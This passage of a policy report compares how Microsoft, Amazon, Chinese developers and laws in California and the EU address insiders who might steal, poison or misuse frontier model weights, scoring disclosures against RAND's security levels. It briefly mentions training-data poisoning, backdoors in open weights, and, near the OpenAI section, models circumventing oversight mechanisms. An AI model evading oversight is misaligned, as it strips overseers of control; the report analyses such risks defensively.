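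Microsoft wrote that its framework governs "first party frontier model development", meaning models that Microsoft builds itself. This coverage has become more important as the company builds more of its own models. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) announced seven new in-house models in June and described plans for a "superintelligence lab".

If its most capable models are high-risk, Microsoft would limit access to their weights to core research, safety and security teams. Microsoft is clearer than Meta or xAI about who may access weights. The restriction excludes other staff, such as the sales department, but Microsoft doesn't describe any further controls on core researchers, who have the most opportunity to steal a model. It says its measures for these models will protect against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" but doesn't mention second-person approval,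 expiry dates, background checks or monitoring of staff.

The limit also applies only once Microsoft has rated a model as high risk. Below that level, its most advanced models get "robust baseline security protection", a term Microsoft does not define. For critical models, Microsoft expects that it will likely need tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging in the future, as well as physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold weights. These measures would make theft considerably harder, but Microsoft wrote that the security practices for such models still need work.

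Microsoft told the UK government in 2023 that it logged access requests to identify anomalies. Its 2026 framework doesn't repeat this, though Microsoft probably still does it.

The framework refers to outside certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but Microsoft cites these for its products, and the auditors may never have examined which researchers can copy the weights of an unreleased model. The framework also doesn't cover most models that Microsoft hosts for other companies, so a Microsoft engineer who maintains servers running OpenAI's models would generally fall outside it. It does apply to another company's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

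### Amazon's permission groups

Amazon gives the most direct description of access by its own model teams. Its software engineers and data scientists must belong to the correct "Critical Permission Groups" before they can access or operate on any model systems or data. They must also log in with a hardware security token from a company-managed device.

Amazon says it regularly audits these groups to keep them as small as possible. Within each team, software updates each person's permissions based on her job and whether she is on call. Suppose 60 engineers take turns handling emergencies, with ten on call each week. If only those ten have the extra permissions, a hacker who steals a random engineer's password has a one in six chance of getting them. This protects less against a dishonest engineer, who can wait until she is on call.

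Amazon also doesn't permit data-centre technicians to log in to the services running on the servers they handle. Engineers who can log in usually have no reason to enter the building, so a member of either group might need help from the other to steal weights. Employees who don't work in a data centre every day must give a business reason to enter, and their access is temporary.

Amazon is the only one of the four that says it runs background checks on employees, as far as local law allows. It also monitors their access to sensitive resources for unusual patterns, and a security team follows up on anything suspicious. Its examples of sensitive resources are code repositories, wiki pages and design documents. It doesn't mention model weights, though they are presumably included. In February 2025, its insider-threat team was "building additional capabilities" to track attacks on AI models,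 but Amazon gave no date for completing them.

Amazon staff can make local, temporary copies of model data for experiments and testing. Amazon encrypts these copies, which protects them if someone loses a laptop or intercepts a transfer, but not from the employee who made the copy, who must be able to decrypt it to use it. If "model data" includes complete sets of weights, the number of people who can make such copies matters more than the strength of the encryption.

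Wang and colleagues gave Amazon no points for insider-threat detection or for limiting access to weights by job, but they scored the company before it published this framework. The framework would probably have earned Amazon the point on access. It might also have earned the point on detection if they accepted monitoring of code and design documents as covering its models. Amazon described these controls as its existing security baseline, so it seems to have had many of them for years. Its earlier zeros may therefore have been due more to limited disclosure than to missing controls.

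### Could brief documents hide mature security?

The same may be true of the other three. A safety framework is a policy on catastrophic risk, so a company may see no reason to describe its ordinary personnel checks there. RAND wrote in 2026 that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the kind of measures needed at its lower security levels. Some of the missing detail may also belong in the confidential reports to regulators that Delaney and colleagues propose.

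This defence is more convincing for some companies than for others. Microsoft has long sold security products and protected other companies' secrets, so it very likely monitors its own researchers. Meta has a central team for detecting and investigating theft of weights, which suggests a working programme even though Meta says little about insiders. The defence is weakest for xAI, because it admitted that someone had bypassed one of its internal controls.

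RAND's comment offers limited support in any case, because it was a guess about likely practice and concerned the lower security levels. Protection against a company's own staff begins only at SL3.

A company with good security is about as likely to publish a brief document as one with bad security, so judging its security requires other evidence. The most useful would be an audit that covered the right systems. xAI could ask its SOC 2 auditors to confirm that they examined the storage that holds Grok's weights and tested a sample of the permissions. The auditors could also test the review of prompt changes by trying to make a harmless change without approval.

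A record of the security team catching an insider before any files left would also help, since by xAI's own account it detected Li only afterwards. For Meta, figures showing that fewer people can copy weights than a year ago would be good evidence that "heightened access controls" have a practical effect.

Little of this would help a thief, and some of it would take almost no effort to disclose. Microsoft and Amazon already share SOC 2 reports with their cloud customers. Either company could add a sentence to its framework stating whether those audits cover the systems it uses to train its own models.

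## Disclosures by Chinese developers

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have each published a safety framework, though they wrote little in it about their own staff. In November 2025 the best-known Chinese developers seemed not to have one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a comparison of eight companies, lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu (now Z.ai). Much of what Chinese companies have said about safety is in collective documents, which a company can sign without describing its own practices.

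### What open release leaves secret

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, as Meta did with Llama. Publishing weights narrows the question of staff access but doesn't remove it.

In August 2026, Z.ai had a strong reason to keep the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, secret for a while. The model had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other widely used software, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, reports that Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. An engineer who posted the weights online in the first week would have ended the staged release. Z.ai and Concordia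 AI did not describe who could copy the weights before publication.

Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three zones. Developers would publish the weights of green models, release yellow models in stages or to limited groups, and suspend the release of red models. The effectiveness of the red zone depends heavily on restricting staff access, since a model too dangerous to publish still exists as files on the company's servers, perhaps for years. Yet the framework does not limit which employees may copy those files.

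Following the framework could also leave a company with a version of its model that its own staff have made as dangerous as they can. Anyone can retrain an open model, so Tse and colleagues want developers to retrain it for harmful purposes themselves before release and measure how dangerous it becomes. If the results are bad enough to stop the release, this version is probably the one a malicious insider would most want. A rule on who may use it and when the company must delete it would help. Once a model is public, this version matters much less, because outsiders can make their own.

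Some models' weights are never released. Alibaba, for example, did not release those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, so it has to protect them for as long as Anthropic or OpenAI protects theirs.

Open release has mixed effects on the risk of tampering. Outsiders can examine open weights for flaws and check the developer's claims about them, which is much harder with a closed model. But most developers of open models withhold the training data and code, so an outsider who found a backdoor could hardly trace it to the person who planted it. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix would reach only the downstream developers who install it.

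Chinese developers disclose little about their training data in their technical reports. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that Alibaba's report on Qwen3 gave safety-related data filtering one to three sentences and that DeepSeek's report on R1 did not mention it. The survey covered technical safeguards, not staff, but a company that doesn't describe how it filters its data is unlikely to describe who is allowed to change it.

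### Five companies

The table shows which commitments five leading developers have signed and the nearest thing to information about their internal controls.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | Nearest public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Press reports of travel limits on staff |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | A report on alignment, red-teaming and content screening |
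| Moonshot | No | No | Reported curbs on cyber offence in its Kimi models |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | Yes | The open-weight framework and the staged release of GLM-5.3 |
| ByteDance | No | Yes, through its cloud unit, Volcano Engine | A reported new department for AI data and safety |

None of this sets a rule on which employees may copy unreleased weights or use a model without its usual refusals. Alibaba's report, which Concordia AI's newsletter covered in *AI Safety in China #20*, is about how its models behave and what users can get from them. The curbs on Kimi, which the newsletter mentioned in an October 2026 headline, presumably also concern model behavior and what users can get.

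ByteDance's new department is the most relevant of these to tampering. It handles the sourcing, cleaning and quality checks of training data for the company's models, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). A central team might notice a suspicious addition that a busy research group would miss, but it could also give a few people a lot of control over the data. The article does not specify whether anyone outside the department reviews its changes.

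Like the American companies, Chinese developers may have controls they have not disclosed. Alibaba, for example, runs a large cloud business, so it very likely logs access to its most valuable files.

### The industry commitments of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The English copy in the AGORA database lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest".

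Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that these commitments strongly resemble those made at Seoul seven months earlier, citing the promises on red-teaming, transparency and organisational structures. Unlike the Seoul text, however, the Chinese commitments mention neither insiders nor model weights.

The third commitment, on data, comes closest to addressing insider access. Signatories promise to encrypt "operational data" and restrict access to it to protect business secrets, users' privacy and the files that users upload. A company's weights are certainly a business secret, so a generous reading could include them. But the Chinese text, which CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) repeats, makes this reading less likely, because it refers to business data (业务数据) and goes on to require that AI models not output this information illegally. The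 commitment seems meant mainly to prevent chatbots from revealing customers' documents, rather than to stop engineers from copying the models.

The same commitment does more for integrity, because signatories promise to detect and promptly deal with data poisoning. That would cover an employee who plants harmful examples in the training data as well as an outsider who plants them on the web. It is more specific than anything on training data in the White House commitment on weights. However, the signatories did not promise to have a second person review changes to the data, and an employee who knows how the company checks for poisoned data can try to avoid detection.

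In the fourth commitment, companies promise regular penetration tests and a response plan with clear responsibilities. Both apply to the infrastructure used to deploy AI systems, so the commitment might not cover the research machines that hold unreleased models.

CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes, released an updated version of the commitments in July 2025. The first five are essentially unchanged. The sixth now includes a promise to prevent the abuse of AI systems in "high-risk scenarios", which could cover abuse by staff but doesn't mention them. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, five more companies joined, none of them Moonshot. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as absent from this second round, but Concordia AI counts the five as additions to the original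 17 signatories, so DeepSeek, one of the 17, would still be included.

The commitments are not legally binding. CnAISDA describes them as industry self-regulation, with no penalty for companies that ignore them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-affiliated institute that leads the effort, said it would promote them through disclosure and testing, and it has published short summaries of 43 common practices online. Concordia AI found these "relatively generic", with little detail on what any one company does. In the fifth commitment, signatories including Alibaba and DeepSeek promise to proactively disclose their safety and security governance measures, which outsiders could cite when asking those companies about staff access to weights.

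Z.ai's voluntary pledge at Seoul is the only pledge by any of the five companies that explicitly covers insiders and unreleased weights. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Z.ai has since come closer by helping to write the open-weight framework, but the framework is mostly advice to developers in general. It contains little about Z.ai's own practices apart from the release of GLM-5.3, so it falls well short of a company policy on severe risks.

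### The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. The framework is a guideline, and neither organization can require developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba to follow it.

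Like the safety policies of Western companies, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* has "red lines", meaning unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", meaning early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. Insiders are less central to it than to those policies. AI45Lab's page on the framework gives the source of misuse risk as "External malicious actors", which excludes an employee who asks an unrestricted model for help with a pathogen. Of the other three categories of risk, loss of control concerns the model's own behaviour, accidents concern errors, and systemic risks concern a poor fit between AI and social institutions. Deliberate harm by staff doesn't clearly belong in any of them.

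The open-weight framework has a similar gap. Tse and colleagues list "internal factors" among the sources of threats, but their examples are a misaligned model and biased training data, not people inside the company. They then divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups by skill and money, from ordinary users to well-resourced teams. That makes sense for a model that everyone can download, but access matters more before release, when a junior engineer with permission to read the weights can do something that a rich criminal group outside the company can't.

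For internal governance, the open-weight framework relies on version 2.0 of the main framework, which Tse and colleagues describe as focusing on risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability. A committee might prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it would do little to stop one person from leaking the model unless it also decided who gets access and checked that the company enforced its decision.

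The laboratory has also tested models against the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the first round, which assessed models in seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and deception. *Special Edition* counts 18 models in that round. The results can help show which models would be dangerous if misused, but they contain no evidence about how well the developers guard them.

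### The reported travel limits at DeepSeek

In March 2025, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding some employees' passports so that they could not travel abroad freely. About two weeks earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. Both reports are more than a year and a half old, so they are weak evidence of DeepSeek's practice in late 2026.

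If the reports are right, the travel limits protect what employees know, because an engineer who can't leave China is harder for a foreign company to hire and for a foreign intelligence service to question. This is a reasonable priority for a company that releases its weights publicly, since its training methods, unpublished results and plans may be worth more to a rival than a model that will soon be public.

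The travel limits wouldn't stop an engineer from sending a file abroad, or a foreign agent from approaching her online or in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters. Nor would they stop her from poisoning the training data or misusing an unreleased model. Like the US directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, they are aimed at foreigners, not at misuse by insiders.

### Chinese rules and standards in 2025 and 2026

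The most prominent government-backed document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in September 2024 by TC260, a national standards committee. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as a "toolbox" rather than hard law. Version 2.0 followed in 2025 and, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (October 2025), paid much more attention to open models. It calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses, all of which concern what happens after release.

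TC260 issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) explains that this version has a separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents, and that it distinguishes risks in the technology itself from risks in its application and from wider, derivative risks. The first category could plausibly include weak protection of a model's weights, but the category alone doesn't establish how many people should approve access to them.

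China also revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to include AI. *AI Safety in China #23* judges that the revision creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and is mainly a policy signal. The same issue covers a TC260 practice guideline of 22 September 2025 on classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. If a company's access controls failed and an employee stole or altered a model, the company might use the guideline to decide how urgently to respond.

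New Chinese export controls on AI followed in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI described them in a headline as "not the end of open weight". Like the reported travel limits, the controls apply to what crosses the border. They might give a developer another reason to watch where its unreleased weights go, but a company could comply with them and still let any researcher in its Chinese offices, acting alone, copy or change a model.

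## What California and the European Union require developers to disclose

California and the European Union have adopted rules that mention both model weights and insiders. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders, and to follow what they publish. The EU has a much more specific list of security measures, but companies report most of the information about them to a regulator rather than to the public.

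### California's duty to publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

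This requirement covers tampering as well as theft, so it is broader than the 2023 White House commitment. However, it applies to changes to the weights themselves. When an employee poisons the training data, the weights change during a training run that the company authorised, so a developer could plausibly leave data poisoning out of its disclosure.

SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for access. A company that gave every engineer permanent access to its weights could arguably comply by describing this accurately. But a developer has to comply with its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable and gives its lawyers a reason to keep the text vague. If a company promises that every request will need a second person's approval, it risks a violation the first time an engineer gets around the rule. It runs much less risk by promising "appropriate access controls".

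Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These descriptions may not help readers much. Anthropic, for example, cited "public safety considerations" for redacting its footnote on second-person approval, and readers can't tell from that phrase whether the rule has exceptions.

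### Risk from internal use

The framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Under the final version, the summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

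SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition would cover an employee getting expert-level help with a biological weapon from an unfiltered model. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an attack that an employee directs may not count. The definition doesn't mention secret loyalties or political bias.

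Developers must also publish a report on each new model before or when they release it to third parties. They don't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2, however heavily staff use it. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as a release, so giving it to contractors who rate its answers probably doesn't either.

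The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if someone has stolen or altered a model's weights, but only if this led to death or bodily injury. If an employee sold a copy of the weights to a rival, the company might never have to report it. Anthropic's two contractor failures don't seem to have met the definition of an incident, since Anthropic found no theft of weights and no evidence of injury.

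### Whistleblowers and penalties

The whistleblower provisions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably covers a security engineer who guards the weights, but may not cover a researcher who happens to notice that a colleague has kept access for too long. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the researcher. Legislators removed contractors from these provisions late in the bill's drafting.

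A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. If the law had applied in 2024 and had covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's job, it might have protected him for sending his security memo to OpenAI's board, but probably not for sharing another document with outside researchers. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on any investigation.

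The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. By RAND's figures, training GPT-4 cost about 78 times the current maximum. Only the Attorney General can sue. A developer can incur the penalty by violating its own framework, failing to publish or report what the law requires, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. This exemption might cover Anthropic's failure in February 2026 to mention its unfiltered contractor platforms, since the company apparently didn't know they were unfiltered.

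### The EU's measures on insiders

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has an appendix of security measures, several of which directly concern insiders. Signatories agree to:

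- keep an internal register of every device and location that stores weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device
- authorise only the people and software that need access to weights, and check these permissions at least every six months
- harden the interfaces that give access to unreleased weights, for example by limiting the rate of output, and limit how many people can use interfaces without such protection
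- run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them
- train people to recognise and report insider threats
- check training data for signs of tampering
- test the integrity of personnel periodically

The measure on interfaces resembles Nevo's proposal to let most researchers use a model without being able to copy it. The background checks also cover the administrator of an approval system, whose status was unclear under Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider.

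The appendix doesn't require a second person to approve access, though, and it doesn't require permissions to expire. If a company reviews permissions only every six months, an employee who changes teams the day after a review could keep her old access for almost six months. On these two points, signatories commit to less than Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were doing.

Companies also have some freedom in how they follow the code. A recital in the chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recognises more efficient alternatives if a company can show they work at least as well. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that companies must specify which attackers, including insiders, their measures are meant to stop.

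### What the public can see

Each signatory sends the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, its framework and a report on the measures it has implemented for each model. The AI Act requires the Office to treat this information as confidential. Companies publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out details that would weaken their security.

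| Information | Public | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California: how the developer protects unreleased weights | Yes, apart from redactions | Can read the published framework |
| California: how it manages risk from internal use | Yes, apart from redactions | Can read the published framework |
| California: its assessments of that risk | No | Gets summaries, normally every three months |
| EU: the safety framework | Summary, where needed | Gets the framework |
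| EU: security measures implemented for a model | Summary, where needed | Gets the model report |

An EU official might therefore learn that a company has completed its background checks, while the public learns only that it screens staff. This arrangement is close to the confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues proposed. It protects details that could help a thief, but outsiders have to trust the AI Office to notice a weak answer.

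### Who signed the EU code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance were not on the list, but their absence doesn't show whether they had refused to sign or never considered it.

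Companies that don't sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the AI Act if it covers their models, but they can choose another way to demonstrate compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, while the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Those powers allow the Commission to request information, demand access to a model or order its recall.

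### New York's RAISE Act

New York adopted its own law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't yet explain any disclosures. Its path broadly fits a pattern noted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the most demanding state AI bills have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

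### What Anthropic's framework added

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

In its announcement of the framework, Anthropic wrote that it covers how the company protects model weights, and that much of the content "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The announcement doesn't mention insiders. Anthropic had already disclosed in May 2025, four months before California's governor signed SB 53, that access to weights required a second person's authorisation and expired automatically. The law therefore didn't produce Anthropic's most important disclosure about its own staff. Anthropic published the list of ten controls after the law took effect, but did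 so in a Risk Report under its voluntary policy.

### What OpenAI's framework added

The evidence that these requirements produced new information is stronger for OpenAI. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. Four rows in OpenAI's list of security measures cover the protection of unreleased weights, hardened interfaces, insider threats and security assurance. Four consecutive parts of the EU appendix cover the same subjects in the same order, with nearly the same headings. The code therefore very likely prompted OpenAI to write a separate entry on insiders.

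The 2024 account focused on logins, approvals and networks. In the new entry, OpenAI states that "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened and subject to regular training", and that it monitors for anomalous activity. Until then, the main evidence that OpenAI vetted its staff closely was a newspaper report based on unnamed sources. OpenAI still leaves out most of the details in the EU measures.

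| EU measure | OpenAI's public statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on people who could reach weights or the systems controlling access | Screens employees and contractors | What the screening involves |
| Training on insider threats | Regular training | Whether it covers insider threats |
| Permission checks at least every six months | Regular review of interface access | How often |
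| Limit on the number of people using unhardened interfaces | Access limited to authorised personnel | Any number or limit |
| Checks for tampering in training data | None in the list | Whether OpenAI does this |
| Periodic tests of personnel integrity | None in the list | Whether OpenAI does this |

OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive, so the last two rows don't show that it lacks these measures. It may have described them to the AI Office.

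OpenAI's coverage of internal use is more troubling. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessment to released models, and "in some cases" to internal models, for risks from circumventing oversight mechanisms. SB 53 seems to cover more than that, because it gives a model's evasion of oversight as one example of the risk from internal use. An employee who asks an unreleased model for help with a pathogen isn't circumventing oversight in the same sense, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the framework would handle such a request.

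### Other traces of the EU code

The code may also explain why xAI replaced its claim about stopping non-state attackers with a promise to document a "Security Goal", since the term comes from the code and xAI had signed the relevant chapter. If so, the code led xAI to mention insiders explicitly, but xAI also dropped a claim outsiders might one day have been able to test.

Google appears to have kept a single framework for both its own policy and compliance. In April 2026 it added a list of possible measures that overlaps with the EU appendix. Both include background checks, sandboxes and checks for tampering in training data. Google may have arrived at these common measures independently, but the timing is consistent with EU influence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but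 described the frameworks as having "weak teeth".

### Two documents, one of them binding

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy alongside the document they wrote for compliance. Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures companies can't quietly abandon transparency practices. This is true of Anthropic's SB 53 framework, because a developer must publish and justify any material change to that framework within 30 days. But the penalty for breaking a framework seems to apply only to a company's SB 53 framework.

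Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, including its exclusion of sophisticated insiders, remains voluntary, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably is too. If OpenAI broke its own rule by continuing some work on Astra in August 2026, California might have no case against it unless OpenAI had also broken its compliance framework or made a misleading statement. Companies can therefore put their most specific promises about insiders in the document where breaking them has the weakest legal consequences.

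### Whether the texts name executives or owners

None of these texts singles out executives or owners as insiders. SB 53's phrase "internal or external parties" is broad enough to include everyone, but it applies only to unauthorised acts, and the company decides who is authorised. The law mentions officers and directors only in its whistleblower provisions. The company must share reports from the internal channel with them each quarter, except with an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

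The EU appendix refers to "employees and contractors", and OpenAI uses the same words. On a plain reading, those words would cover a chief executive who is an employee, but they might not cover a controlling shareholder with no job at the company. OpenAI mentions executive leadership only among those who can propose changes to the framework, and gives its boards an oversight role. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention executives or owners in connection with access to weights.

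### Checking compliance

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks. The Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. This is a serious weakness for rules on insiders, because people outside the company can't see whether a second person approved a request, and an engineer who skipped the approval is unlikely to report it.

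From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports will contain only anonymised totals, so they might show that employees are reporting problems, but not which company's weights are at risk.

The AI Office is better placed to check, since it receives more detailed reports and can ask for more. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter said they expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. With that many staff, the unit could examine each company's access records in some depth. The experts also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, because they thought existing EU law protected whistleblowers too weakly.

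## How security researchers and raters judged the disclosures

The EU's AI Office can ask a company for more detail, but researchers outside government mostly have to rely on what companies publish. Their most detailed standard for judging protections against insiders comes from RAND (2024), which lists the measures it would expect at each of its five security levels. Public ratings of AI companies cover many more subjects, but in much less detail when it comes to a company's own staff.

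### What RAND asks at each level

RAND does not expect SL1 or SL2 to stop insiders, but some measures at those levels would hinder them. Each level in the table adds measures to those of the levels before it.

| Level | Main measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Only relevant groups of employees can reach the weights; a log shows who opened them and when |
| SL2 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; the company prevents stray copies or searches for them; the whole development team may still have access |
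| SL3 | Limits on how many people have each kind of access; no permanent access; two people approve changes to sensitive code; background checks for all staff, with extensive screening every six months for those who can reach weights |
| SL4 | Reliability checks modelled on those for US nuclear weapons personnel; occasional tests of employees' integrity; a delay of about a day before changes to the code that controls access |
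| SL5 | Nobody works with the system alone; several people approve anything that leaves the isolated network |

At SL3, RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. RAND acknowledged that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally would break these rules, because it gives the user all the weights.

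The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argued that more restrictive interfaces would ease the conflict.

In August 2024, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND benchmarks, said that hundreds of people had access to weights even at the labs he thought most serious about security. If he meant people who could copy the files, those labs had at least ten times RAND's limit of 20. He may have been including people with narrower access, and no developer has published a figure that would show how many people could copy the files.

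### Three developers against the SL3 list

SL3 is the lowest level that covers insiders, so it is the natural one to compare with companies' disclosures. "Not stated" in the table means the company doesn't mention the measure for its own weights in its main public security documents.

| RAND's SL3 measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approve changes to sensitive code | Extra review of some changes | Required for infrastructure code in 2024; "should" apply to critical infrastructure in 2025 | Not stated |
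| Several people approve each full copy of the weights | A second employee approves access; copies not mentioned | Multi-party approval of access; copies not mentioned | Not stated |
| No permanent access | Access expires, but some accounts had standing access in 2026 | Access expired in 2024; not confirmed since | Not stated |
| Limits on the number of people with access | No figure | No figure | No figure |
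| Interfaces that make copying hard | Research tools of this kind planned in 2024 | Hardened interfaces listed in 2026 | Not stated |
| Background checks, repeated for people with access | A trial of continuous vetting considered in 2026 | Employees and contractors screened; no interval given | Background checks; no interval given |
| Insider-risk programme | Yes | Monitoring for insider risks | A dedicated team is one possible measure |
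| Outside testers start with an employee's credentials | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Judging by what they have published, Anthropic and OpenAI come closer to meeting the list than Google does. But even a company that met every item might not be at SL3. RAND meant the benchmarks as a rough tool, more useful for showing that a company falls short of a level than for proving that it has reached it. RAND also warned that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a strict approval rule protects very little if there is a second, less guarded copy of the weights.

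Anthropic's contractor platforms show how this can happen. One SL3 measure says that a sufficiently capable model should have no separate interface that escapes the usual monitoring. Anthropic had such an interface for eleven months, during which it also reported that a second person had to approve access to weights. (Anthropic's ASL-3 is its own standard and, despite the similar name, isn't RAND's SL3.)

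Cloud hosting is another likely mismatch. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, weights stored in the cloud should be on a network dedicated to sensitive data and on machines that no other organisation uses. The benchmark gives Amazon's service for government customers as an example and rules out Amazon's standard service. The LessWrong dispute over whether Anthropic was violating its policy depended on the belief that Claude's weights are in ordinary data centres.

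Some of the benchmark is easy to check but not very informative. RAND asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger. Anthropic's 5.2% in 2025 just exceeds the 5% threshold, though it includes "related roles". Readers can't tell from the figure whether those people monitor what their colleagues do.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

In later work for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. These insights are harder to guard than weights and worth a lot to a rival. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

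Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect insights, because an engineer can simply remember them. The study lists 44 ways to steal insights. Its participants rated the methods that exploit people, such as recruiting an employee or taking advantage of careless talk, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it, as OpenAI reportedly does with "information tenting".

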